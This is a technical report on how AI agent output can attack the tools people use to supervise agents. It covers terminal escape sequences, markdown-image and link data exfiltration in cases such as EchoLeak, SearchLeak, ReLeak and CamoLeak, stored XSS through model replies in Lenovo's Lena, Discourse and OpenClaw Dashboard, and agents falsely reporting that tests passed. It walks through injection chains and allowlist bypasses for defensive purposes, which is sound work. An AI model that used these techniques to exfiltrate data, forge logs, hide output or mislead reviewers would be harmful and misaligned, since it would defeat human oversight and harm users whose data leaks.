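# AI agent outputs as attacks on the tools humans use to supervise them

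## How an agent's text reaches the people who supervise it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a web browser or an email account, over many steps. People supervise agents largely by reading. They follow a chat, watch a terminal, approve or refuse an action, and read back through the logs when something has gone wrong. They do all of this through software. An oversight tool is any program a person uses to read, check or approve what an agent does, and that person is the reviewer.

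Many oversight tools do more with an agent's text than display it. A chat page may download an image because a reply contains its address, and a terminal may clear its screen because the output contains the code for doing so. An agent's output can therefore attack the tool and, through it, the reviewer. It can send out private data, run code in the reviewer's browser, change what is on the screen, or add a false line to a log.

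### From the model to the screen

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, is a convenient example because its source code is public and one of its engineers has described how it works. The model outputs a series of tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a piece of text (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). Software converts the tokens into characters. Tokens arrive a few at a time, so the start of a reply can appear on the screen before the model has generated the rest.

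The characters go to the program that runs the agent, called the harness, as a stream of events, each with a type. If the model has requested a tool call, such as a command that prints a file, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user. Codex then shows the message and gives the user the next turn.

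The harness also keeps a transcript. According to *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex stores each conversation in a database as a "thread", which survives a restart and which the user can resume, branch, archive or roll back. A transcript contains the user's requests, the agent's prose and whatever the tools returned, so the text of a file that the agent opened appears a few lines away from the agent's account of it. The raw record is the part of the transcript made up of the exact characters that the agent produced, before any display has interpreted them.

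The last step belongs to the renderer, the part of a program that turns stored text into what appears on the screen. Some characters it prints, and others it treats as instructions about how to print. Which characters fall on which side depends on the renderer, and reviewers meet an agent's text through quite different ones, in five main places:

- the chat window, usually a web page or an app built like one, which turns the agent's text into headings, links, tables and pictures;
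- the terminal, where coding agents such as Codex run, and where commands and their results scroll past as text;
- the approval prompt, a dialog that asks a person to permit an action before the agent carries it out;
- the log or trace viewer, which lists what the agent did step by step, usually for someone who was not there at the time;
- the review queue, where finished work or flagged conversations wait for a person to accept or reject them.

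Some of what a reviewer reads in these places never went through a chat. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits. The file names, code comments and descriptions of changes that reach the review queue are agent text too.

### Commands inside the text

Suppose an agent's message is the word "done" with two asterisks on each side, preceded by the code that switches a terminal to red and followed by the code that switches it back to the normal colour.

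A plain text editor shows the word, all four asterisks and the colour codes. Each code appears as a placeholder for a character that has no printed form, followed by a bracket, a digit or two and a letter. Markdown is a simple notation that uses double asterisks for bold, so a markdown viewer hides the asterisks and shows the word in bold. The colour codes mean nothing in markdown, and they leave either stray characters or nothing visible. A terminal that prints the message as it stands shows the asterisks but applies the colour codes, so the codes are invisible and the word is red.

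The characters are identical each time, and none of the programs has malfunctioned. The asterisks and colour codes are both examples of in-band control: commands to the display that travel in the same stream as the text. An escape sequence is a run of characters that a terminal interprets as a command instead of printing. Language models can produce these too. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, from the security blog of that name, reports that many models can emit the control character that begins them.

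Commands that make text bold or red are harmless, but some renderers also execute commands that can, depending on the program, move the cursor back over lines already printed, load something from the internet or start a script. The renderer cannot determine from the characters alone whether a command came from the tool's developer, the agent or a stranger whose web page the agent copied.

Earlier in the path, this confusion need not arise. Bolin shows that each item Codex sends to the model has separate fields for its type, its role (such as developer, user or assistant) and its content. If the software handles both fields properly, nothing written in the content field can change the role field. This separation is easily lost on the screen, where a label such as "user" or "approved" is displayed as text beside the agent's own text.

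### What a reviewer needs from a display

A reviewer who relies on a display needs three things from it. This three-part division is this report's own, and later sections use it to sort the published cases.

Displaying a message should have no side effects, such as sending a request to an outside server, running code in the reviewer's browser, or changing the reviewer's settings or files. Published cases that break this rule include chat windows that leaked data by loading a picture and dashboards that ran a script from a stored conversation. These cases are awkward for supervision because the damage happens when a reviewer opens the transcript, so a careful reviewer who opens every suspicious transcript runs more risk than a less careful one.

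The display should show everything in the raw record, or at least mark anything it leaves out. Invisible characters break this rule, and so do terminal commands that overwrite earlier lines. The rule can also conflict with the requirement that displaying text have no other effect, because the obvious way to stop a command from running is to delete it before display, which hides part of what the agent wrote from the reviewer. MITRE's *CWE-150*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a permission dialog that removed escape sequences from a file name and so showed the user the wrong name to approve.

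Even an accurate display may have gaps that no renderer can fill. In Codex, the model's reasoning items contain a readable summary and an encrypted part that only OpenAI's server can decrypt. This gap results from a decision about what to disclose rather than a display flaw, but a reviewer should know that the encrypted part is there.

Finally, it should be clear who wrote what. A transcript mixes text from the user, the agent, the harness and outside sources, and a log adds entries from other programs. If an agent's text can pass for a log entry, a system notice or the user's consent, a reviewer who reads every character correctly may still misunderstand what happened.

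One flaw can break several of these rules at once. For example, a command that clears a terminal and prints a fake prompt does something other than display text, hides part of the record, and makes the text appear to come from a different source.

### Injected agents and misaligned agents

In most published work, an agent produces text that attacks its supervisors' tools because of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, uses the term more broadly. Its 2026 definition, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), covers any input, from an attacker or an ordinary user, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

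Planted instructions can enter through the agent loop. In Bolin's worked example, a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file, the model requests a command that prints the file, and the harness appends the file's contents to the conversation. If a stranger had written an instruction into that file, the model would have received it in the same run of tokens as the user's request. Role labels indicate how much weight the model should give each message, but nothing enforces the ranking. A database can distinguish commands from values, and a browser can distinguish markup from text if the developer has encoded the text properly. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing tools, notes that a model has no equivalent. The model is thus open to in-band control, just as the terminal is, but one stage earlier.

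A scenario in OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* combines the two stages. A user has a tool summarise a web page that contains an injected instruction to collect sensitive material from the user's conversation. The model encodes the material and sends it to the attacker's server, with no check on the output. The attacker only had to write a web page, and needed no direct access to the user's computer or the summariser.

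An agent that an outsider steers in this way is an injected agent. A misaligned agent works against its supervisors because of aims it acquired in training. The same characters affect a renderer in the same way in both cases, so fixing the renderer helps against both. When investigating an injected agent afterwards, someone can find the planted text and remove it. Respan warns, however, that an injection that reaches the agent's long-term memory also affects later sessions. With a misaligned agent, there is no planted text to find, and filtering what the agent reads does nothing. Some cases fit neither type. In MITRE's example for language models, the attacker slips material into the training data. A model could also emit a control code by accident.

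It is hard to say how often prompt injection succeeds outside the laboratory. OWASP used public incident databases for the 2026 edition of its list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. It gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, although it would have dropped off the list on incident count alone. OWASP explains that teams defend hard against prompt injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but labelling could account for some of the gap. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, its catalogue entry on unvalidated output from generative AI, notes that many flaws reported as prompt injection look like ordinary injection flaws in which the hostile input happens to come from a model.

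### How the standards classify these flaws

The web page summary scenario falls under improper output handling, the OWASP category that fits this subject best. OWASP defines it as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. It advises treating the model "as any other user", so a program that always checks a stranger's comment before displaying it should check the agent's reply in the same way. The category extends beyond oversight tools to model output that goes straight into a database query or a system shell without anyone reading it.

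The category's number changes between editions, so references to it need the year. It was LLM02 in 2023 and LLM05 in 2025, and since August 2026 it has been LLM10, while LLM05 now means data and model poisoning. Its scope has also expanded in ways relevant to oversight. Invicti reports that the new text explicitly covers terminals and code editors that interpret escape sequences, and renderers that fetch outside resources named in a model's output. The fall from fifth place to tenth is weak evidence that the problem has shrunk, since a vote by practitioners makes up three quarters of the ranking and the incident record only one quarter.

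OWASP ranks risks to an application. MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues the underlying software mistakes in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Three CWE classes recur in the published cases.

In cross-site scripting (XSS), which MITRE catalogs as CWE-79, a web page runs code contained in text that it was only meant to display. In stored XSS, the dangerous text stays in a database or visitor log until a page loads it. An agent's transcript reaches a reviewer the same way. *CWE-79* warns that the attack is especially dangerous when the victim has administrator rights, because the script acts with the victim's access. People who supervise agents often have such rights.

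CWE-117 is a weakness in which a program builds a log message from outside input without neutralising the special characters in it. Whoever supplied the input can then add entries or change how software reads the existing ones. A forged log can cover an attacker's tracks or, according to MITRE's *CWE-117*, implicate somebody else. It can mislead programs as well as people, since many organisations use software to pick out the important events before a person looks.

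CWE-150 covers escape and control sequences that one component passes to another without neutralising them. MITRE traces the attack to at least 1994 and describes a burst of research in the early 2000s. After a suggestion from Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA, MITRE added language models to the entry in version 4.20 of the CWE catalogue, published on 30 April 2026. The entry now lists model output as a source of such sequences, and includes an example with an AI agent and guidance for developers to neutralise or strip the sequences before output reaches a terminal or any other renderer that would process them.

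MITRE discourages classifying flaws in oversight tools under CWE-1426, the class written for generative AI, and asks analysts to look for the root cause among the older classes first. Where a product should have escaped a model's output (rewritten the special characters so that they are displayed as text instead of interpreted as instructions), MITRE points to CWE-116, the general class for missing escaping. This is fairly good news for oversight tools, because web and terminal developers have known about these mistakes, and many of the repairs, for decades. The agent is a new source of text, which the tools' developers did not think to distrust.

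### Output that is merely false

An agent can also mislead its supervisors in plain words. It can report that all the tests passed when two of them failed, or argue so well for a bad plan that the reviewer agrees to it. Even a perfect display, with every character visible and the agent's name beside the message, would not prevent this deception.

OWASP lists false reports separately, under misinformation, which covers incorrect or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a decision. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches all of OWASP's 2025 risks to CWE classes except misinformation, which has no CWE class because it arises from what models generate and not from a mistake in the software around them. Checking the agent's claims against other evidence helps with a false report, but escaping the text does not. The two problems are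 hardest to separate in approval prompts, since a dialog can mislead through a flaw in how it displays an action or by faithfully repeating the agent's untrue description of it.

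## Images and links that send data out when a reply is displayed

A chat window displays a picture by requesting it from a web address in the reply. If an agent has put private data into that address, the request sends the data to whoever runs the server. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has reported this flaw to many vendors, ranks it among the most common security flaws in applications built on language models (*Trust No AI*, 2024).

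### How an image address carries data

An agent can include a picture in a reply by writing a short description and a web address in Markdown. The picture itself never passes through the model. The chat page converts the Markdown into HTML, and the browser requests the picture from that address without asking the user, as it does for pictures on ordinary web pages.

In a web address, the site's name is followed by a path, which usually identifies a file, and often by a string of further values. The server's owner decides what those parts mean and can log every address that browsers request. Suppose an agent compromised by prompt injection has read an email containing the code name of a planned merger, and its reply includes an image whose address ends in that name. When the user's browser displays the reply, it requests the image, and the server logs the address, including the code name.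 The data is sent even if the server returns no image and the user sees a broken-image icon or nothing at all.

The user does not have to click on anything, or even read the reply, so the attack can also work when someone else opens the transcript later. The stored transcript still contains the image address, and a log viewer that renders markdown turns it back into an image each time the page is opened. If the chat window blocked the image but the log viewer does not, the data first leaves when a reviewer investigates. The request contains only what the agent wrote into the image address, plus the time and the reviewer's network address, so it does not expose the reviewer's other files. The published cases all began in live use of an assistant, but it is a fairly safe inference that a log viewer would leak in the same way, because the process does not depend on how old the text is.

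### Links that wait for a click

A link can carry data in its address too, but the browser sends nothing until someone clicks. The user may notice something odd before clicking, but the chance is often poor because a link's visible text can differ from its address. In February 2024 Rehberger found an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An email with planted instructions made Copilot search the user's inbox, put what it found into a link in invisible characters, and ask the user to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon, which had a similar problem in its business assistant Amazon Q, stopped displaying links.

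Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams fetch a page as soon as a link to it appears in a message, so that they can display a preview. Rehberger points out that an attacker can use this to send data out without anyone clicking the link. An agent might therefore write a link that sends nothing when displayed in the agent's own chat window but leaks data when the agent or a colleague posts the same text to a team channel. Rehberger advises developers to turn off these previews for model output.

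### The reports of 2023 and the vendors' first fixes

Roman Samoilenko described the image attack on the web version of ChatGPT in 2023. Rehberger demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat the same year. By the end of 2024, Rehberger had listed eleven affected products, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and five Google products.

In 2023, Microsoft fixed the flaw in Bing Chat and its Azure AI service, Anthropic fixed it in Claude, and Google fixed it in Vertex AI. In 2024, Rehberger reported the same flaw in two other Google products, NotebookLM and AI Studio, and thought the one in AI Studio might have returned after an earlier fix. Google also fixed its coding notebook, Colab, though Rehberger said some risks remained.

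OpenAI introduced a feature called url_safe to stop images from leaking data, but did not add it to all its apps at once. In December 2023, Rehberger found that the ChatGPT phone apps lacked it. The Mac desktop app, released in 2024, lacked it too. By then ChatGPT had a long-term memory, where a web page or document could plant an instruction. Rehberger showed that such an instruction would make ChatGPT quietly send out everything it and the user wrote in later conversations, for as long as the instruction stayed in memory.

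OpenAI had separate renderers for the browser, the phone and the Mac, so fixing one did not fix the others. Oversight tools can have the same problem. If a company displays the same transcripts in a chat page, a phone app and a log viewer, it has to fix each one separately.

Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a running collection of these cases, writes in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that a chat interface is vulnerable if it handles private data, handles untrusted data, and supports markdown images. Most tools for supervising agents meet the first two conditions because transcripts contain both kinds of data. The remaining condition is image support, which developers can deal with in four ways.

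### Permitting only certain sites

A web page can give the browser a content security policy (CSP), a set of rules about what the page may load and run. One rule lists the sites the page may load images from, and the browser won't request an image from a server that isn't on the list.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had such a list, and researchers have got data past it three times. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the earliest attack, which Aim Labs discovered. Before answering an employee's question, Copilot retrieves relevant emails, files and chat messages. The attacker sends the employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks about a subject the email seems to cover, Copilot retrieves the email, follows the instructions, and puts sensitive material from the conversation into an image address.

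Microsoft had three defences. A classifier meant to catch planted instructions missed the email. A filter removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but it recognised only the usual markdown syntax for an address, and markdown allows others. The third defence, a list of permitted sites, stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server.

Aim Labs found that the list allowed two Microsoft services, one in SharePoint and one in Teams, that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Microsoft, and Microsoft's server passed the data on to the outside address. The SharePoint attack worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, while the Teams attack required no action from the victim.

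The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) separates two results of the Aim Labs work: a link that leaks data when someone clicks it, and an image that leaks data without a click. The usual label for the second, "zero-click", is slightly misleading because the victim did not have to open the email but did have to ask Copilot something. That requirement offers little protection to someone who uses Copilot every day.

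EchoLeak could expose anything Copilot was working from, including the chat history and retrieved documents. Ravia adds that an attacker could make Copilot omit the malicious email from its cited sources, so the user would not have seen where the reply came from. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the public report to 11 June 2025. Two days later, Abdullahi (2025) reported in *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* that Microsoft had mitigated the flaw. Microsoft told the discoverers that no customers were affected.

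Ravia's report also included the list of permitted sites. The list had about thirty entries, one of which was Bing, and many covered every address under a domain.

A year later, on 15 June 2026, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which described a leak through Bing. This attack did need one click, but everything after that was automatic. The victim followed a link to Microsoft's own site, which opened Copilot's enterprise search with the attacker's instructions already filled in as the query. Copilot searched the victim's mail and put the result in an image address. The address pointed to Bing's image search, which was on the list, and Bing's server fetched the outside address contained in the request.

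Microsoft had a filter that turned any HTML in a reply into plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished the reply. Since a reply appears on the screen as the model generates it, the browser had already displayed the image and sent the request by then. Varonis advises cleaning model output at the moment of display, and the same advice applies to any live view of an agent at work.

SearchLeak could expose emails, emailed security codes, calendar entries and company files. Microsoft fixed it as CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports less severe numerical scores of 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue.

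In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by Cato AI Labs, the former Aim Labs under a new owner. The image attack, CVE-2026-124115, again took its instructions from an unread email and used Bing to send data out. The browser loaded an image through Bing, and Microsoft's servers passed the data to an outside site. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account, compares this with the channel in SearchLeak and notes that the earlier attack needed a click. Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, at least six weeks after SearchLeak was published. Microsoft fixed the image route on 15 November.

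Each time, the list stopped the browser from contacting the attacker directly, but a permitted site contacted the attacker on the browser's behalf. Varonis recommends that security teams look for any permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by a user. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow when the list has thirty entries that cover whole domains, because any product team may add a new service to one of them. A short list of sites that only store files would be much stronger. With any list, pictures from other sites do not appear, which matters more to someone researching holidays than to someone reviewing transcripts.

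### The two ReLeak routes that involve no displayed image

Better handling of images would not have stopped the other two ReLeak attacks. In one, CVE-2026-124132, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document that included an address containing private data. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and in Cato's tests this processing sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended. Nobody had to open the document. In the other, CVE-2026-78501, the researchers broke the network isolation around Copilot's code interpreter, a closed environment where Copilot runs small programs, and code running there sent the data out directly. Antipov notes that Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave such environments.

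*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft closed the code interpreter route on 17 September and the saved-file route on 11 November. Microsoft made both fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The severity score of 8.6 applies to the code interpreter flaw, not to ReLeak as a whole.

The saved-file route more closely resembles the image attack. In both, a program fetched an address because it was processing a document, and the only difference is that no person was viewing the saved file. An oversight tool that indexes transcripts, makes thumbnails or exports reports to PDF may fetch addresses in the same way in the background, where rules for the reviewer's browser don't apply.

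Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published, and the other discoverers' reports describe none. All the reports come from companies that sell security products and have an interest in making such flaws sound alarming. But Microsoft issued fixes for all of these attacks, so there is little doubt that they worked. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak.

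### Fetching pictures through a proxy

A proxy is a server that fetches pictures for the reader. The outside site receives the proxy's request, which doesn't identify the reader. But a proxy that fetches any address will still pass on whatever data the address contains. Bing did this in SearchLeak, although no one had intended it to act as a proxy.

GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, has a more careful design. Its proxy, Camo, fetches a picture only if the address carries a cryptographic signature, which GitHub adds when someone submits a document. An agent cannot produce a signature, so it cannot put a secret in a new address and have Camo fetch it. GitHub's browser policy also blocked pictures from sites that GitHub does not own. GitHub relied on these two measures to defend Copilot Chat, the assistant that answers programmers' questions on the site.

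Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack on GitHub Copilot. In June 2025 a researcher at the company hid instructions in a comment on a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. GitHub lets users write comments that do not appear on the page, but Copilot could still read them. Anyone who asked Copilot about the pull request received the instructions along with the answer, and Copilot then had the same access to private code as that person.

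To get the data out, the researcher had GitHub sign a set of image addresses in advance, none of which contained a secret. Copilot then displayed a selection of them in an order that spelled out the private text, which the outside server could reconstruct from the sequence of requests. Camo checked every signature correctly, but its design didn't account for data leaving through the choice and order of addresses rather than inside an address.

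The researcher, Omer Mayraz, obtained access keys for Amazon's cloud and descriptions of undisclosed security flaws from private projects, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*. Legit Security gives the vulnerability a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. GitHub had fixed it by 14 August 2025. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) dates the public account to 8 October.

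A proxy's main advantage is that it keeps pictures on the page. It also protects the reader's network address, but somebody has to run and secure it. In light of CamoLeak, a stricter version could fetch each picture once, at the time of signing, and afterwards serve only its own copy. Displaying a page would then cause no outside request, and the order of the pictures would reveal nothing. This would work for documents that people submit, but not for addresses that an agent writes on the spot, because the fetch at signing would itself deliver the data.

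### Displaying no images

GitHub switched off all images in Copilot Chat instead of repairing the proxy. After an earlier report by Rehberger about Copilot Chat in the code editor VS Code, it had blocked only images from untrusted sites, according to Willison.

A complete ban on images is the easiest remedy to reason about because there is no list to maintain and no request for an attacker to redirect. None of the published attacks described here sends data through an image in a tool that displays no images. However, a complete ban is hard to achieve because markdown's image syntax is only one way a tool may load an image.

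In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and found fifteen security issues. One agent, called A2 in the study, could draw diagrams from text descriptions using a built-in component called Mermaid. A description can include a picture, which Mermaid fetches from a web address. In the researchers' test, A2 read a planted instruction in a Git issue (an entry in a project's list of problems and requests), opened a settings file outside the project, and found an access key. It then wrote a diagram with the key in a picture's address. Displaying the diagram immediately sent the key to the researchers' server.

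A2 never asked the user for approval during this sequence. Many coding agents ask before they run a command or contact a website, but not before they draw a diagram, which counts as display rather than an action. Lee and colleagues stress that data could leave without the user's consent because the renderer needed no approval. A user might therefore choose the strictest setting for every approval option and still lose data through a picture in a diagram.

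The vendor had already received a report of the renderer flaw when Lee and colleagues reported it, and has since patched it. The researchers do not name the agent or explain how the patch works. They tested the attack on a private code repository, so their result shows that it was possible but not how often it might succeed against real projects.

A ban on images also leaves links in place, so whether to display links is a separate decision. Amazon removed links from Amazon Q, which inconveniences readers more than an image ban does because they can no longer go straight from a claim to its source.

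An image ban has little effect on a coding assistant, but it makes an agent that compares furniture or produces charts much less useful, and a reviewer supervising an agent that works in a web browser may badly want the screenshots. A tool can still show screenshots if it stores them itself and builds their addresses from its own records, not from the agent's text. For other images, it can show the address as plain text and load the picture only if the reviewer asks, as some email programs do. These images can then leak data only if the reviewer clicks to load them, which is an improvement but relies on the reviewer's judgement.

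### Fetching only addresses that are already public

The remaining remedy checks the whole address instead of the site. The tool fetches a picture only if its address is in an index of addresses that a search crawler has already found on the public web, because an address that was public before the conversation began cannot contain anything from that conversation. If an agent composes a new address containing someone's password, that address will not be in the index, whichever site it points to, and the tool will not fetch it.

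Based on the discoverers' descriptions, this check would have stopped EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the image route of ReLeak, though none of the three reports tested such a check. In all three attacks, the browser requested an address on a permitted Microsoft site, so a list of permitted sites would not have blocked the request. The stolen data made the full address new, which a lookup of the full address can detect.

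A tool that checks addresses one at a time would miss the message in CamoLeak, because the attack used image addresses that existed before the victim asked anything and encoded the message in their order. Limiting the number of images in a reply would reduce how much data could leave this way, but would not stop it entirely. Any check that runs in the display program protects only the programs that have it, as OpenAI's trouble with url_safe illustrates.

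The check allows far more of the web than a list of permitted sites does, so it inconveniences ordinary users less. It still blocks harmless pictures that are new, that exist for only a few minutes, or that a site generates for one reader. This is a larger drawback for oversight tools than for a consumer chatbot, because reviewers mostly need internal pictures, such as charts of a test run or screenshots from the agent's session, and no public index contains their addresses. The developers would have to make an exception for the company's own servers and then, as with any list of permitted sites, make sure that none of those servers fetches outside addresses on request.

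## Agent output that runs as code in a reviewer's browser

An image address can send out only the data the agent wrote into it. A script is more dangerous because it runs inside the page, with whatever access the reviewer has. Cross-site scripting (XSS), the flaw that lets text on a page run as a script, is much older than AI agents. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it first, as did the previous year's list.

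A web page reaches the browser as text that mixes the words to display with HTML tags, which are instructions enclosed in angle brackets. Some tags make words bold or load a picture, and others start programs written in JavaScript. If a page inserts a stranger's comment into this text unchanged, the browser processes any tags in the comment as part of the page. Escaping prevents this by replacing each angle bracket with a code that the browser displays as a bracket. The reader then sees the tag as the stranger typed it, and the browser doesn't run it.

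A browser's same-origin policy prevents a script on one website from reading data on another, such as an email open in the next tab. *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, a chapter of the course text for the university class CS 161, explains that XSS defeats this policy because the browser runs any script an attacker gets into a site's page as the site's own.

Users can do little to protect themselves from cross-site scripting (XSS), even stored XSS, where the text may stay in a database for a long time before anyone opens it. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cross Site Scripting* points out that users depend on the server to neutralise the text.

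### What a reviewer's session opens

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session token, a long random value that the browser returns with every later request. The browser often stores it in a cookie, a small piece of data kept for that site. Anyone with a copy of the token can act as that person until it expires. Developers can hide the cookie from scripts, but a script in the page can still make requests from the victim's browser, and the site will accept them.

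A reviewer's session may give access to every user's transcripts, along with the files and database records that the agents read, whereas an ordinary user's session usually gives access only to that user's own conversations and settings. A reviewer's session may also allow changes to the tool's settings and, in some products, to the agents' instructions.

### Support staff at Lenovo

Lena is the customer service chatbot on Lenovo's website. In August 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and any visitor could talk to it. When Lena could not help, the visitor could ask for a human, who would open the saved conversation.

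Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack that used one message of about 400 characters. The message began with an ordinary question about a laptop, then got Lena to answer in HTML that contained a script. Lenovo's server saved the reply in the conversation history without removing the script, so the script ran each time a browser loaded the conversation. It ran first in the attacker's own browser. After the attacker asked for a human, the support worker's browser loaded the conversation, ran the script and sent the worker's session cookie to the attacker's server.

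According to Cybernews, an attacker with the cookie could log in to the support system without a username or password, read live chats with other customers and possibly look up old ones. A script could also have changed what support staff saw on their screens or recorded what they typed. Cybernews also suggests an attacker might run commands on Lenovo's systems and spread to other computers. The researchers did not try this, and a script in a web page cannot ordinarily do it, so this claim is much weaker than the finding about cookies.

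ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot* reports that the researchers found the flaw on 22 July 2025 and told Lenovo the same day. Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and had mitigated the flaw by 18 August. It confirmed the XSS flaw in a statement to Cybernews but did not describe the fix. Cybernews calls the flaw critical but gives no numerical score.

### Forum moderators

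Discourse is open-source software for running online forums. Its AI triage feature has a language model read posts and act on the ones that meet a forum's criteria. The listed actions range from adding a post to the review queue to deleting it and silencing its author. Staff who open the queue see the model's reply as part of the reason for the flag.

Discourse displayed that reply without escaping it. MITRE's *Discourse has Stored XSS in AI Triage Automation* (2026), the public record for CVE-2026-27740, attributes the flaw to a system that "trusts the raw output" of the model. An attacker needed only an ordinary forum account and a post that got the model to flag it and include a script in its reply. The script ran in the browser of any moderator or administrator who viewed the flagged post.

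Forums have to expect hostile code in their members' posts. Here the dangerous text was the model's comment on a post, and that comment came from inside Discourse's own software. The model had, in effect, moved an outsider's text from a place where the developers expected hostile code to one where they did not.

The flaw was rated medium severity, at 5.1 out of 10. The score was not higher because exploiting the flaw requires an account and the script was judged able to do only limited harm to the confidentiality and integrity of data. That judgement seems to understate the harm from code that could run in an administrator's session. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation on 20 March 2026, the day after the record appeared.

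Discourse released the fix in versions 2026.1.2, 2026.2.1 and 2026.3.0-latest.1, and advised forums that could not update immediately to turn off AI triage. The small patch, reproduced in SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-27740*, escapes both the model's reply and the name of the automation that raised the flag before inserting them into the flag message.

The same queue had another stored XSS flaw that summer, though nothing in the public record links it to model output. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72727* (2026), the flaw affected only forums that had changed or disabled Discourse's default content security policy. On forums that kept the default, the policy protected moderators even though hostile text had reached their page.

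### Administrators of agents

OpenClaw Dashboard is a web interface built only for monitoring and managing OpenClaw agents, which can receive messages through chat channels. An independent developer maintains it. Its opening page lists the agents' sessions and shows the start of the latest message in each.

The dashboard inserted those messages into the page as HTML. *CVE-2026-66421*, an advisory from the security company IONIX, explains that anyone who could send a message to an agent could plant a script, even without a dashboard account. The script ran when an administrator opened the dashboard, even if they didn't open a transcript. The list cut messages to 60 characters, according to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw Dashboard Stored XSS via lastMessage Session Field*, but a script can fit within that limit.

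Unlike the Lena and Discourse attacks, this one may not have required the model to do anything wrong. IONIX describes the outsider's own message as carrying the script, and that message would be in the transcript even if the agent ignored it. But the dashboard displayed the latest message from the transcript without escaping it, so a script in the agent's reply should have run too.

An attacker who sends one agent a short message could steal the administrator's session token and use administrator-only functions, including one that changes the instruction files of the agents on the dashboard. This is worse than an ordinary prompt injection, which may last only until the session ends, because the changed files remain until somebody notices them.

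*CVE-2026-66421* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 on the current version of the standard scale and 9.3 on the previous one. It lists the flaw's publication date as 30 July 2026. IONIX found no patch when it wrote its advisory, and OpenCVE's *OpenClaw Dashboard Stored XSS via lastMessage Session Field* (2026), updated on 24 September, still listed no fix or workaround.

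The advisories also contradict each other about which versions are vulnerable. VulnCheck, which assigned the CVE number, lists versions up to 1.1.0, whereas IONIX lists 1.1.0 and all later versions. An administrator running a newer version cannot tell from the advisories whether it is safe, and would do better to assume it is not.

IONIX recommends keeping the dashboard off the public internet and restricting who can send messages to the agents. Restricting messages matters more here, because a firewall around the dashboard doesn't stop a script that arrives through the agent's chat channel and runs in the browser of an administrator already behind the firewall. The firewall does make a stolen token harder to use from outside.

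There is little sign that anyone has exploited the flaw. IONIX mentions "ongoing exploitation attempts" but describes none. The phrase reads like standard wording, since IONIX recommends immediate patching in the same sentence and no patch exists. According to OpenCVE, a public demonstration is available, but the flaw is not on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

### The user's own computer

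OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that runs on the user's machine. In versions before 1.1.10, starting it in a terminal also started a web server, which provided a chat page in the browser and an API that let programs control OpenCode. One API function could start any program on the computer.

MITRE's *Malicious website can execute commands on the local system through XSS* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-22813, describes a chat page that rendered any HTML in the model's replies without sanitising it to remove dangerous tags. The page also had no content security policy, so a script in a reply could call the function that starts programs. The same-origin policy did not block the call because the chat page and the control interface shared one address.

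The developers' advisory, republished as GCVE's *GHSA-C83V-7274-4VGP* (2026), describes an attack that used a conversation written by the attacker rather than a real reply from a model. The chat page accepted links that made it load conversations from another server. When a user followed such a link, the page displayed the attacker's conversation, and the script in it could run commands on the user's computer. The advisory treats the unsafe display of replies as a flaw in its own right, but says it needed the link feature to become a one-click attack. In principle, prompt injection could instead have put the script in an agent's real reply, if the user read that reply in the browser and not in the terminal.

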